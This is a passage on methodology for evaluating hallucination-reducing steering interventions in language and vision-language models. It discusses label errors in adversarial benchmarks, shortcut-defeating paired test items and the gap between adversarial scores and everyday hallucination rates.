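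Adversarial selection also brings in more labelling mistakes, because an object that usually appears in a scene is more likely to be present despite being labelled absent, perhaps half hidden. In *RePOPE*, Neuhaus and Hein (2025) relabelled the images and found that 0.3% of the objects labelled absent in the random set were present, compared with 2.2% in the adversarial set. Ambiguous cases were also more common in the adversarial set, at 7.3% compared with 1.3%. These mistakes matter most for good models. On the adversarial set, PaliGemma2-3B said "yes" to only 64 of the 1,500 objects labelled absent, but about 33 of the 1,500 were present. If it recognised all 33, about half of its apparent hallucinations were correct answers.

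Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, found a similar problem in language tests. They used each of 18 models to filter out easy questions, then tested all the models on the rest. On MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full set. After filtering with the strongest model, none scored above 45%. But human annotators disagreed more often about the labels of the remaining questions. The ranking of the models also depended heavily on which one did the filtering, and the questions were especially hard for models built on the same pretrained model as the filter.

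A steering study that keeps only the questions its own baseline gets wrong creates the same unfairness and also introduces regression to the mean. It is better to choose hard questions by a fixed rule, as POPE does, or with an unrelated model, and to have people check the labels before testing the baseline or the steered model.

### Questions built to defeat the intervention

Questions that are hard for the model don't necessarily reveal what is wrong with an intervention. An intervention that makes the model say "no" more often will improve its score both on TruthfulQA's questions about common misconceptions and on POPE's questions about objects that aren't in the image. To test the intervention, the researcher has to think of the shortcuts it might be using and write questions for which each shortcut gives the wrong answer.

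Take a "truthful" direction found on TruthfulQA and added to the model's activations while it writes. It might work by making the model deny surprising claims, reject the premises of questions, refuse to answer, or prefer long and negative phrasing. A suitable test set would include these items:

| Type of item | Example | Right response | Shortcut that fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| True but unusual fact | Do wombats produce cube-shaped droppings? | Yes | Denying anything surprising |
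| Matching false claim | Do wombats lay cube-shaped eggs? | No | Agreeing with anything surprising |
| False premise | In which year did Marie Curie win her third Nobel Prize? | She won two | Accepting every premise |
| Matching true premise | In which year did Marie Curie win her second Nobel Prize? | 1911 | Rejecting every premise |
| Plain question with a less familiar answer | What is the capital of Burkina Faso? | Ouagadougou | Refusing when unsure |
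| Reversed phrasing | A short, positive true answer and a long, negative false one | The true answer | Preferring negation or length |

Each false-premise question should be paired with a matching true-premise question, and the main score should be the share of pairs in which the model gets both right. A model that rejects every premise gets half of the questions right but none of the pairs. Accuracy on each kind of question is also useful. If steering raises accuracy on false premises from 60% to 80% and lowers it on true ones from 80% to 60%, the average stays at 70%, but the separate figures show that the model now rejects more premises of both kinds.

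An intervention meant to help a model read images needs different test questions. *H-POPE* (2024) includes useful ones about attributes that are present in the image but belong to a different object, such as whether the cup is blue when the cup is red and the plate is blue. An intervention that only makes the model notice blue things will fail that question.

*Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (2026) similarly tests steering that makes a model follow a supplied passage instead of its memory. It checks whether the model uses the passage, and whether it still gives its original answer when there is no passage or a distracting one. Each test has 500 questions.

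About 160 items of each type give an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point change if 20% of the labels change, according to the earlier power formula. Someone who knows how the researcher found the feature but hasn't seen the steered model's answers should write the items. A second person should check the items' reference answers against sources, and both should finish before anyone runs the test.

In a second round, the writers can talk to the steered model and look for anything that makes it fail. These items belong in a separate set because the writers kept them for steering's failures, so they would make steering look worse than the baseline even if both failed equally often overall.

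### Why adversarial results don't give everyday rates

The hallucination rate on an adversarial set depends on how hard its writers tried to make models fail. Lin and colleagues warn that TruthfulQA may overestimate or underestimate how truthful a model is in real use, because they didn't collect its questions from real users. It may also overestimate or underestimate how much an intervention reduces hallucination in real use.

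Suppose 2% of the questions people ask a model contain a trap, such as a false premise, and the other 98% are ordinary. The model hallucinates on 50% of the trap questions and 5% of the ordinary ones. Steering lowers the rate on trap questions to 30% but raises the rate on ordinary questions to 6%, because the model now rejects some true statements.

| | Baseline | With steering |
|---|---|---|
| Questions with a trap (2%) | 50% | 30% |
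| Ordinary questions (98%) | 5% | 6% |
| All questions | 5.9% | 6.5% |

The intervention lowers the hallucination rate by 20 points on an adversarial set of trap questions, but raises it slightly in everyday use. If traps made up 10% of everyday questions, the overall rate would instead fall from 9.5% to 8.4%. The researcher therefore needs to know how common each type of question is in everyday use, which can't be learned from the adversarial set.

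To estimate how often a model hallucinates in everyday use, the researcher needs a random sample of real questions from the setting where people will use it. If trap questions are rare, the researcher can include extra ones, but must know how much more likely they were to be selected and weight the results to correct for it. This correction doesn't work for questions that someone invented to make a model fail, because they weren't sampled from real use.
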